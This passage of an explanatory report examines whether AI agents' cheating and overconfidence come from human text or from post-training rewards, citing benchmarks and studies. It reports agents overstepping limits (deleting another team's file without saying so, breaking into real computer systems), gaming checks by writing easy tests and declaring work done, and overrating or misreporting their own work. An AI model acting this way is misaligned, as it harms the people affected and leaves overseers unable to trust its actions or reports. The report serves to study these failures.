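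### Differences between commercial models

Researchers who lack this access can compare finished models instead. If developers pretrain on broadly similar public text but differ in their later training, large differences in how often their models cheat should come mostly from the later training.

In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan published a suitable comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI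 та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives results for several of the other models:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
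| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The odds of cheating were about 209 times as high for Gemini 3.8 Flash as for GPT-6.2 Astra. If both base models had cheated equally often, later training would have to account for a difference of 5.3 units of reward/β. If the pretraining text were the only cause, the base models' odds of cheating would already have to differ by a factor of 209, which is hard to believe when both text collections come largely from the public web.

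However, the developers' text mixtures differ, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Some developers may filter more heavily, buy more private archives or use more text written by earlier models, which could pass on those models' habits. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a small amount of text about AI at the end of pretraining had a large effect on a model's choices, so two collections could be mostly alike and still differ in a small part that has a large effect. Google's results help a little in separating the effect of text from other causes, because models from one company probably have more text in common than models from rival companies, yet Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a 19-fold difference in odds. But these models also belong to different generations and may differ in size.

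Ability could also explain some of the gap. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that a model that can do a task honestly has less to gain from bluffing, so a weaker model should cheat more. But IBM's researchers found that exploits became more frequent as models grew more capable, perhaps because a capable model finds more loopholes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests, attributes the behaviour largely to specific training techniques and "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

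The differences between models were much smaller in the British tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. This is compatible with Gray Swan's results, because these models are all from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newer models did best in Gray Swan's test. The two companies' models differed more in how they cheated. OpenAI's mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Anthropic's got around the restrictions of their test environment.

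Some of the variation may come from how models interpret their instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with ordinary instructions, but only 8.5% of the time when the instructions included detailed prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. If one model treats anything not forbidden as allowed and another does not, the two could get very different scores on the same test. That default may be a product of post-training, but it is not the same as a tendency to deceive graders. Four models cheated more under the strictest instructions, so the effect of a prompt also depends on the model.

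Even so, the fivefold difference from instructions leaves much of the 209-fold difference unexplained, and later training is the most natural source of the rest. But Gray Swan's test measures cheating, and a model that seldom cheats might still oversell honest but incomplete work.

### Whether resemblance is evidence of copying

The imitation account is attractive because the models' habits resemble those of employees. But the convergence account would also explain the resemblance. Busy managers and graders both notice a visible failure more readily than an omission, so each would teach the same habits. In the same way, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move through water, although dolphins descend from land animals.

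The resemblance between agents and employees supports copying only to the extent that copying predicts it better than rewards do. Suppose agents would have a 90% chance of resembling employees if they had copied them, and an 80% chance if rewards alone had shaped them. Someone who started with equal odds on the two accounts should then raise the probability of copying only from 50% to 53%, so even a striking resemblance is very weak evidence.

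This convergence argument works only for features that both kinds of judge reward. If agents share a human habit that brings no reward, copying is a much better explanation, as it was for the model that told a customer it was wearing a blazer. Supporting the imitation account therefore requires examples of unrewarded, humanlike habits related to overselling or cutting corners.

The excuses models make for breaking rules may come from human text, but reinforcement learning could also encourage them. During the break-in at Hugging Face, an agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu quotes this as a sign of single-minded optimisation, but it also reads like something a person would tell himself before breaking a rule. UK AISI found that models, when asked about their own cheating, described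 it as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed, although some may have misunderstood the rules. Greenblatt's agents used excuses to satisfy AI reviewers, and an agent trained with such reviewers would have been rewarded for this. Training can make even an excuse that nobody reads more likely, because reinforcement learning strengthens the whole of a successful attempt, including the reasoning that led to the rewarded action.

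*Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of bidding, comes closer to showing a useless habit. Its agents competed for bids, and their deception rate was above 0.84 even before the researchers let them adapt to the competition. When the instructions explicitly allowed deception, the agents put more of it into their bids. For GPT-5, the measure of this rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but the agents did not win more often. The competition in the experiment therefore can't have taught them the extra deception. It may have come from rewards in earlier training, or from the agents treating permission as a hint to deceive.

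The best example is a habit that Anthropic calls biased reasoning and traced through its own training. It examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises whose instructions wrongly said they had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. People do something similar when they interpret evidence in whatever way lets them carry on.

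Anthropic found instances of biased reasoning in records of its reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on. The company infers that its training tasks do not directly reward the habit. By the reweighting formula, a constant share means a gain of about zero, so the habit would have existed before reinforcement learning began. It could have come from human text or from text written by earlier models. The imitation account depends on results like this. If false claims of completion showed the same flat rate, the reward account would be hard to defend.

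But the same investigation is also evidence that, whatever the habit's original source, its frequency in a finished model depends a great deal on what developers do after pretraining. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Adding training tasks meant to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning, and the habit has generally become rarer in Anthropic's newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

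## Where overconfidence comes from

Overconfidence is easier to trace to a stage of training than corner-cutting is, because researchers can give the same factual questions to a base model and to the assistant built from it, and check both against the right answers. The results depend on how they measure confidence, since a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. One measure is the probability the model gives each possible answer, which chatbot users normally don't see. Another is the wording of its answer, such as "definitely", "I think" or "90% sure". A third is whether it guesses or responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

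### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% sure of 60 of its answers, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It is 60% sure of the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on the 40 answers and overconfident by ten points on the 60. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

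expected calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|, summed over groups

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. The model in the example has an error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or six percentage points. An underconfident model also gets a high error, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap. A model with no knowledge of the subject could be perfectly calibrated on a four-choice test by giving each option a 25% chance, but its answers would be useless.

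### Base models and the assistants made from them

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. After post-training, the match was much worse.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six newer open models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects:

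| Model | Right answers, base | Right answers, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 4 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 6 points | 42 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 10 points | 25 points |

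Every assistant was slightly more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated, and in each family the smaller assistant had the larger calibration error. Most of the added error came from the training itself, not the chat format. When the researchers gave the assistants the questions as plain text, without the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, their average error fell only from 22 points to 19, against 6 for the base models.

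*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on trivia questions that the models answered in their own words. One of the models was OLMo 2, whose developers released checkpoints from different stages of post-training, and every stage harmed its calibration.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 name Paris, for example, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. In more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, while many assistants were overconfident. The researchers also compared three versions of one Mistral model. Training on example conversations did little harm to calibration, but further training on pairs of better and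 worse answers left the model badly calibrated.

The next-token loss can account for this difference. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from the answers it rates most likely, and pretraining would probably make such an easy improvement. Training on example conversations uses the same loss. Preference training and reinforcement learning don't, so nothing in them keeps the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one step of this explanation, but it also predicted a less obvious result. Base models that reasoned through maths problems before answering were no longer well calibrated. They were *under*confident, as their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in too few of the 50 samples.

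This evidence is hard to reconcile with the imitation account. People are often badly calibrated, like the finance executives whose stock market forecasts were much less reliable than they thought. Yet a model trained only to predict human text gives probabilities that are about right. This may be partly because the model learns from many writers at once. If 70% of the writers who mention Australia's capital name Canberra and 30% name Sydney, a model that matches the text will be 70% confident in Canberra, even if every writer is certain.

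Pooling doesn't help where most writers err in the same direction. The loss fits a model's probabilities to the text rather than to the facts, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on questions about common misconceptions. Status reports could be another exception, because a base model trained on optimistic reports could be perfectly calibrated to the reports but overconfident about the work. The studies above used trivia, maths and school or professional subjects, for which the correct answer is usually the common one in print. They don't show whether base models are well calibrated about whether a job is done.

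### Confidence in words

Post-training has a less consistent effect on a model's stated confidence. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) asked three pairs of base models and assistants how likely their chosen answers were to be right. On an easy science test, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% of the answers right, but the base model's stated confidence averaged 49% and the assistant's averaged 90%. The assistant got 68% and 76% right on two harder tests, and its average was still 91% or 92%, which looks more like a standard phrase than an estimate.

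But on the easy test, the assistant's stated confidence was the more accurate of the two, since 90% is closer to 82.2% than 49% is. Post-training worsened the calibration of the models' probabilities in all nine comparisons, but it reduced the error in their stated confidence in six of them. The Qwen assistant's stated confidence was still *lower* than its accuracy on all three tests.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that the average error in stated percentages rose from 39 points in base models to 61 in assistants. But they asked the models about all four answer options, three of which were wrong. Post-training apparently makes models state more confidence in almost any answer. This can reduce the error when a model was underconfident in its best answer, but greatly increases it when the answer is false.

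The same researchers found that assistants were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 it was 8 to 22 points. Only one option in each question could be right, but when the options appeared as the model's own, its confidence in all four added up to between 198% and 315%. An agent that rates its own work also sees the answer as its own.

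Models may have learned from text to trust their own answers, since people do the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that an answer in the model's own turn is evidence that the model was confident, since it would otherwise have given a different one. Running this test on base models might have helped separate the two explanations, but they didn't do so.

### What graders reward

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's choices between answers and then rates new ones. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models rate answers higher simply for expressing confidence. They took pairs of better and worse answers and gave each answer a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward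 models consistently rated the more confident copy higher. They did so even for the worse answers, where high confidence ought to lower the rating.

On a test of common sense, models that had gone through this kind of training gave mostly high confidence scores, while earlier versions of the same models gave a wider range.

Leng and colleagues then changed the reward. In one version, they removed the confidence score s (between 0 and 1) from the reply, had the reward model score the rest, and adjusted the result:

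adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward of a reply that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 from the reward of one that scores one point below. In another version, researchers retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. Both changes produced better-calibrated models than standard training did. With the retrained reward model, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on school maths problems was 6.44 points lower, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. The pretraining text was the same in each case, so the difference must come from the reward. This is direct evidence for the reward account of stated confidence.

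Human preferences still contribute to overconfidence, because reward models learn from human choices. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which reward models scored plain statements highest, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain that…" lower, and hedged ones below zero. A model trained on such scores would learn to drop "I think" from its guesses and state them as facts. People influence the model here as judges rather than authors, so removing overconfident writing from the training text would not change their preferences.

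Automatic grading creates a different incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the usual scoring of tests, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, its expected score is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

That is never less than the zero it would get for admitting ignorance, so guessing can't lose. Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score becomes:

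p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. That threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses one point and 90% when it loses nine.

A well-calibrated model taking a 100-question test might be 90% sure of 60 answers and 10% sure of the other 40. It can expect to get 58 right and 42 wrong if it answers every question, or 54 right and 6 wrong if it answers only the 60 it is surer of. Answering every question scores higher, 58 to 54, if the test counts only right answers, but lower, 16 to 48, if it also subtracts a point for each wrong one.

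Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests of language models, including SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its scoring guide might rank "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts. The researchers propose that test designers penalise errors and state in the instructions the confidence threshold t above which a model should answer.

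This can explain how models behave only if developers also train them on similar scores or choose between versions by their test results, and both are very likely. A bigger limitation is that ordinary scoring rewards guessing but not sounding certain. A model that guessed and added "I'm only 20% sure" would score just as well as one that gave the same answer confidently. Kalai and colleagues' argument therefore explains why models answer when they don't know, but the reward models' preference for confidence better explains why they sound certain.

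Developers can reward an honest statement of confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that reinforcement learning with simple right-or-wrong rewards often worsens calibration. They had models state a confidence q along with each answer, and subtracted a penalty known as the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

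A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average if it states 60% confidence, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. Training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration to developers generally not measuring it, which suggests that such rewards are not yet the norm.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

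Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining also produces confident falsehoods, and would do so even if every sentence in the training text were true. They imagine testing the base model on sorting valid statements from invalid ones, with equal numbers of each. Apart from correction terms that are usually small, the share of false statements the model generates must be at least twice its error rate on this test.

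Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The training text may give one person's birthday thousands of times, another's once, perhaps in an obituary, and many people's not at all. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good guide to how much is missing, an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

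Such a model can be well calibrated and still give answers that sound certain. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may spread its probability over the whole year, but any answer it gives will contain one date and no sign of doubt. When Kalai's team asked the DeepSeek-V3 assistant for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The differences between the dates show that it was guessing, but a user normally sees only one answer.

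A model could learn the flat tone from human text even if the people who wrote it were not overconfident. People who write down a birthday usually know it, and people who don't know it seldom write a sentence to say so. A model trained on such text could learn to state dates without hedging, and then do the same with dates it never learned. Similarly, if most engineers who wrote "all tests pass" had run the tests, a model could learn to write the same sentence without running them. Filtering out dishonest or careless authors would not prevent this kind of imitation.

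### How closely models' wording follows people's

Ulmer and colleagues looked for signs that human text influences how models express confidence. They counted confidence words and percentages in newspaper articles, research papers, books and Reddit comments, and found large differences between types of text. "100%" was very common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who were absolutely certain. "50%" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in research papers.

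They then put questions on various subjects to six commercial models and checked whether the expressions that were common in the text were also common in the answers. They compared the two frequency rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For words, τ was between 0.33 and 0.53, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of word pairs came in the same order in both rankings. For percentages, τ was between 0.06 and 0.47, so some of the rankings were almost unrelated.

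The similarity is moderate at best, and some of it would appear between almost any two collections of English, since "probably" is more common than "conceivably". Ulmer and colleagues also caution that they don't know whether the models had trained on these texts. Word frequencies don't measure overconfidence, which depends on whether the strong words go with right answers. A model could use "certainly" exactly as often as newspapers do and still attach it to wrong answers.

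Some of the bias may come from text that developers use in post-training. The researchers checked four collections of example conversations, and in three of them, expressions that strengthen a claim outnumbered those that weaken it, although many expressions were ambiguous.

In one of their experiments, models answered trivia questions in various roles, including an employee who wants to impress the boss and a suspect under interrogation. The questions stayed the same, but the models' calibration varied drastically with the role. This shows that describing a social situation can change how confident a model sounds without changing its knowledge. It doesn't show that playing an employee reliably makes a model overconfident, because calibration also varied from model to model.

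The best evidence that models copy human ways of expressing confidence comes from a comparison of languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave models the same questions in five languages and asked them to express certainty or doubt with each answer. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge often, while German and Mandarin speakers more often use strong expressions. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak. Strong expressions made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

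Part of this may come from the prompts, whose example phrases came from speakers of each language. Human raters could also have rewarded whatever sounded natural to them. Still, it is hard to explain why a model would hedge more in Japanese unless human usage had shaped it somehow.

The level of overconfidence did not follow the same pattern. Models were overconfident in all five languages, including Japanese, in that many of their strongly worded answers were wrong. The share was about 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or doubtful. Human usage seems to affect which words a model uses more than whether those words are justified.

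*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people more directly. In 2008, the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy found that people overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The models erred in the same directions as people, but their confidence changed much less with difficulty. Claude 3 Sonnet answered expert physics questions in sets of ten and estimated its score after each set. It got 24% right with a calibration error of 65 points, so its estimates must have averaged about nine in ten.

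The error fell to 17 points when the researchers asked the model how many questions it could answer, without having it answer them. This fits the finding that models rate an answer more highly when it is presented as their own. It also makes simple imitation a less likely explanation, because a model that had only learned to overstate its ability should do so before the test as well.

Xu and colleagues also told the models to act as particular kinds of people. A model playing an expert stated more confidence than one playing a layman, though both got about the same number of questions right. These stereotypes almost certainly come from human text, and they fit the idea that a model adopts the manner of the author it is imitating. But when Llama and Claude played people of a given age, sex or race, they mostly became underconfident. If their usual overconfidence came from acting like a person,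 telling them to act like one probably wouldn't have removed it. The comparison isn't clean, because the method used in this experiment tends to produce low confidence estimates on easy questions anyway. All three models are also old by now.

### How often leading models guess

Whether a model answers when it doesn't know varies enormously, even among the best. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that the firm Artificial Analysis uses to measure this, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. At its launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

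hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that were not correct

A model that always guesses has a rate of 100%, and one that admits every gap in its knowledge has a rate of 0%. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these rates for four leading models (the effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers):

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
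|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A model can give some wrong answers without guessing. The well-calibrated model in the 100-question example answers only when it is 90% sure. Of its 46 responses that are not correct, 6 are wrong answers and 40 are questions it declined to answer, a rate of 13%. A rate of 59% is hard to reach without a lot of guessing.

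A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since a model can achieve it by refusing to answer. In an earlier set of results from 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 67% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 43, so 24% must have been wrong. That makes its hallucination rate about 73%, meaning it guessed at most of the questions it didn't know the answer to.

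The odds of giving a wrong answer rather than admitting to not knowing were about 35 times as high for GPT-6.2 Astra as for Gemini 4 Argon. As with cheating, differences in public training text are unlikely to explain so large a gap between laboratories. More likely, developers determine how readily a model guesses, either deliberately or through the way they score answers. The net score works like Kalai and colleagues' rule with a one-point penalty. Training for that score would therefore teach a model to guess only when it is more than 50% confident, while training for accuracy alone would teach it to guess every time.

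The models' ranking on guessing also differs from their ranking on cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra, which guessed the most of these four, cheated the least in Gray Swan's test of agents. If both habits came with a single persona, a careless employee who bluffs and cuts corners, models that guess more should also tend to cheat more. One model isn't enough to be sure, but its results suggest that overconfidence and corner-cutting can have separate causes, and that a developer can reduce one without changing the other.

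## How agents estimate time, cite deadlines and stick with failing plans

How agents handle time is a promising place to look for humanlike habits that training has no obvious reason to reward. Agents have no working day, yet they estimate weeks for jobs that take them minutes and cite a lack of time when nobody has set a limit.

### How long agents expect to take

Stark Insider (2026) describes a software project in which Claude Code estimated a stretch of work at "6-8 hours", roughly a working day, when it had taken 10 minutes.

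Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four models on 68 short tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a summary. Each model estimated how long a task would take it before doing the task. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, overestimated by a factor of four to seven. This is the paper's headline figure for models in general, but it applies only to those two. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, more often guessed too low, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

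The prompt may have caused some of the overestimation. It included "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as example answers, and both are far too long for a task that takes five seconds.

A second experiment avoids this problem, because the models only had to choose which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task labelled harder was quicker, by a fraction of a second to more than 15 seconds. Writing a regular-expression engine (a program that searches text for patterns) took 12.6 seconds, though a programmer might need days, and answering a history question took 13.1 seconds. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11 pairs, as one would expect if it ranked tasks by how long they take people. A model guessing at random would score this badly about 3% of the time. But the test included four models, and if all four guessed at random, there would be roughly a one in eight chance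 that at least one scored this badly. The other three scored close to chance.

Later studies used coding agents and longer tasks. The August 2026 post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that time estimates were about three times too long for Claude Fable 5 and seven times too long for GPT-5.6 Sol. The errors were largest on short tasks and nearly disappeared on some that took hours. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a later version of the same project, with newer models and a revised set of 222 tasks.

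| Model | Tasks | Typical estimate divided by actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68 short tasks | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68 short tasks | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 short tasks | 0.78 |
| OLMo3-7B | 68 short tasks | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent tasks, August 2026 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Agent tasks, August 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent tasks, October 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Agent tasks, October 2026 | 1.4 |
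| Claude Fable 5.1 | Agent tasks, October 2026 | 1.3 |

The newest models look much better, but Sol's figure also fell from 7 to 3 between the two studies, even though the model hadn't changed. The later set had fewer exam-style questions, which an agent can answer in well under a minute. Because the researchers asked for estimates in minutes, an answer of "1" for a question that takes 20 seconds is already three times the actual time.

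Corner-cutting could also make forecasts too long, because an agent that gives up early finishes sooner than it forecast. But it doesn't seem to be the main reason here. Among runs in the August study that scored at least 95%, Fable's forecasts were still 3.1 times too long, and Sol's were 9.9 times too long.

Agents may overestimate how long their work will take partly because nearly all the text they are trained on about how long work takes, from sprint plans to blog posts about a two-week migration, describes people. A model also has no clock, and the prompt doesn't include how many tokens it produces per second, which depends on the hardware. Having no clock could make its estimates wrong in either direction, and the human durations in its training text would explain why they are usually too long.

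Lacking a clock matters a great deal when an agent estimates how long a finished task took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to make this estimate for finished runs. Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 when the record of the run included timestamps, and 5.38 when the researchers removed the timestamps and other time cues. The increase came mostly from short questions.

Models make some allowance for being faster than people. In about 4,100 sessions, the researchers asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times. If Fable was also overestimating its own time by a factor of three, its estimate for the professional was about 12 times its real running time. If that estimate was accurate, Fable was about 12 times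 as fast as the professional but had allowed for only a fourfold difference.

In one extreme case, Fable estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, would take a person 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work. It estimated 480 minutes for itself, which is exactly an eight-hour working day. That is an odd unit for a machine, though a single round number is weak evidence.

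These studies are some of the better evidence for the imitation account. There is no reason for a grader that scores finished work to reward an estimate of three weeks for a ten-minute job, so the long estimates probably come from human durations in text. However, none of the studies tested base models, and the example answers that developers use in post-training also contain human durations.

### The planning fallacy

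People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias called the planning fallacy. If models had also copied this bias, one might expect their estimates to be too short. In 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 56. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, their average forecast was 49 days.

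Agents mostly overestimate how long their own work will take. They may still have learned people's optimism about time, because an estimate that is far too long for an agent can be too short for a person. Suppose a project plan allows three weeks for a migration that ends up taking the team five. A model trained on such plans would learn to estimate three weeks. If an agent gives that estimate and finishes in 20 minutes, it has overestimated its own working time by a factor of 360 (counting 40-hour weeks), but it has also repeated the team's underestimate.

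The timing studies compared agents' forecasts only with the agents' own running times. To find out whether models have learned the planning fallacy, researchers would have to compare the models' forecasts for human projects with how long those projects took.

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested for the planning fallacy by giving eight models decision-making scenarios in two versions, one neutral and one designed to bring out a bias, and scoring how far the answers differed. They repeated the test after a neutral message from a user and after a message that showed one of nine human biases. The planning fallacy was the only bias that consistently grew stronger in all eight models after a biased message. A neutral message also strengthened it, on average by more than 0.08 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias.

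The models therefore did not need to see an optimistic user. Across all nine biases, a message showing the same bias as the scenario had no more effect than one showing a different bias. Under one statistical method, a matching message did have an extra effect, but only for the planning fallacy. The paper reports this effect in seven models in one passage and in all eight in another. Weerasekara and colleagues also compared the size of each bias regardless of its direction, so a model that overcorrected and became too pessimistic would count as more biased. All eight models were post-trained, so the results can't show whether the bias began in pretraining, and most of the models are now old.

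### Whether long estimates make agents stop early

An agent that overestimates how long its remaining work will take could cut corners as a result. Suppose it finishes the first phase of a project in four minutes and estimates that the second will take two weeks. A person facing two more weeks of work might reasonably stop and ask, or settle for a quick patch. The agent might do the same, even though the second phase would take it only another ten minutes. It would then finish small jobs but trim or postpone large ones, where its speed would help most.

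If this is right, models could learn to cut corners just from accurate records of how long careful people take to do their work, and removing careless authors from the training data would not help.

Some users' experiences fit the argument. O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why* describes an assistant that kept proposing to put work off until a later release, although the user had told it not to. When the user had it search about six weeks of chat history, it found more than a dozen such proposals, five of them in conversations that included the rule against deferral. Human teams postpone work because their time before a release is limited, a reason that seldom applies to an agent. The Stark Insider writer got Claude Code to run for 39 minutes by telling it to keep working until at least a stated clock time.

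A comparison between models counts against the argument that long estimates cause early stopping. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents to work on each task for a full set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Fable 5.1 stopped early in 55% of its runs, Sol in 13% and Astra in 3%. Sol should have stopped early most often if the argument were right, because its forecasts were the most inflated. Fable and Astra overestimated by about the same factor, yet Fable stopped early far more often.

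Three models are too few to settle the matter, and stopping early is reasonable when the job is finished. Asking agents to work about 16 times as long improved the score on only about a quarter of tasks. An agent can also keep running until the deadline without doing more work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait. An employee with nothing left to do might also wait, but Astra was following an instruction to fill the time.

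Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, saw early stopping while training agents with reinforcement learning. In their private reasoning, the agents guessed which tests the evaluation would run. They then wrote a few easy tests of their own and declared the job done once these passed. They reasoned about the grader rather than how long the remaining work would take, which favours the view that agents learn to stop early from reward. Fu adds that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, and that better example answers can reduce it considerably. Imitation of the examples used in post-training therefore also matters.

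### How agents rate their own work

An agent has to judge whether its work is good enough before it can sensibly stop. The August study tested this on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation, and hidden tests score the result. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and Sol overrated its score by 7 points, but Opus 5 underrated its score by 11 to 15 points.

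Opus 5 may not be any more modest than the others. Adding these errors to the average true scores gives the average mark that each agent awarded itself:

| Model | Average true score | Average self-rating (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 82% to 86% |

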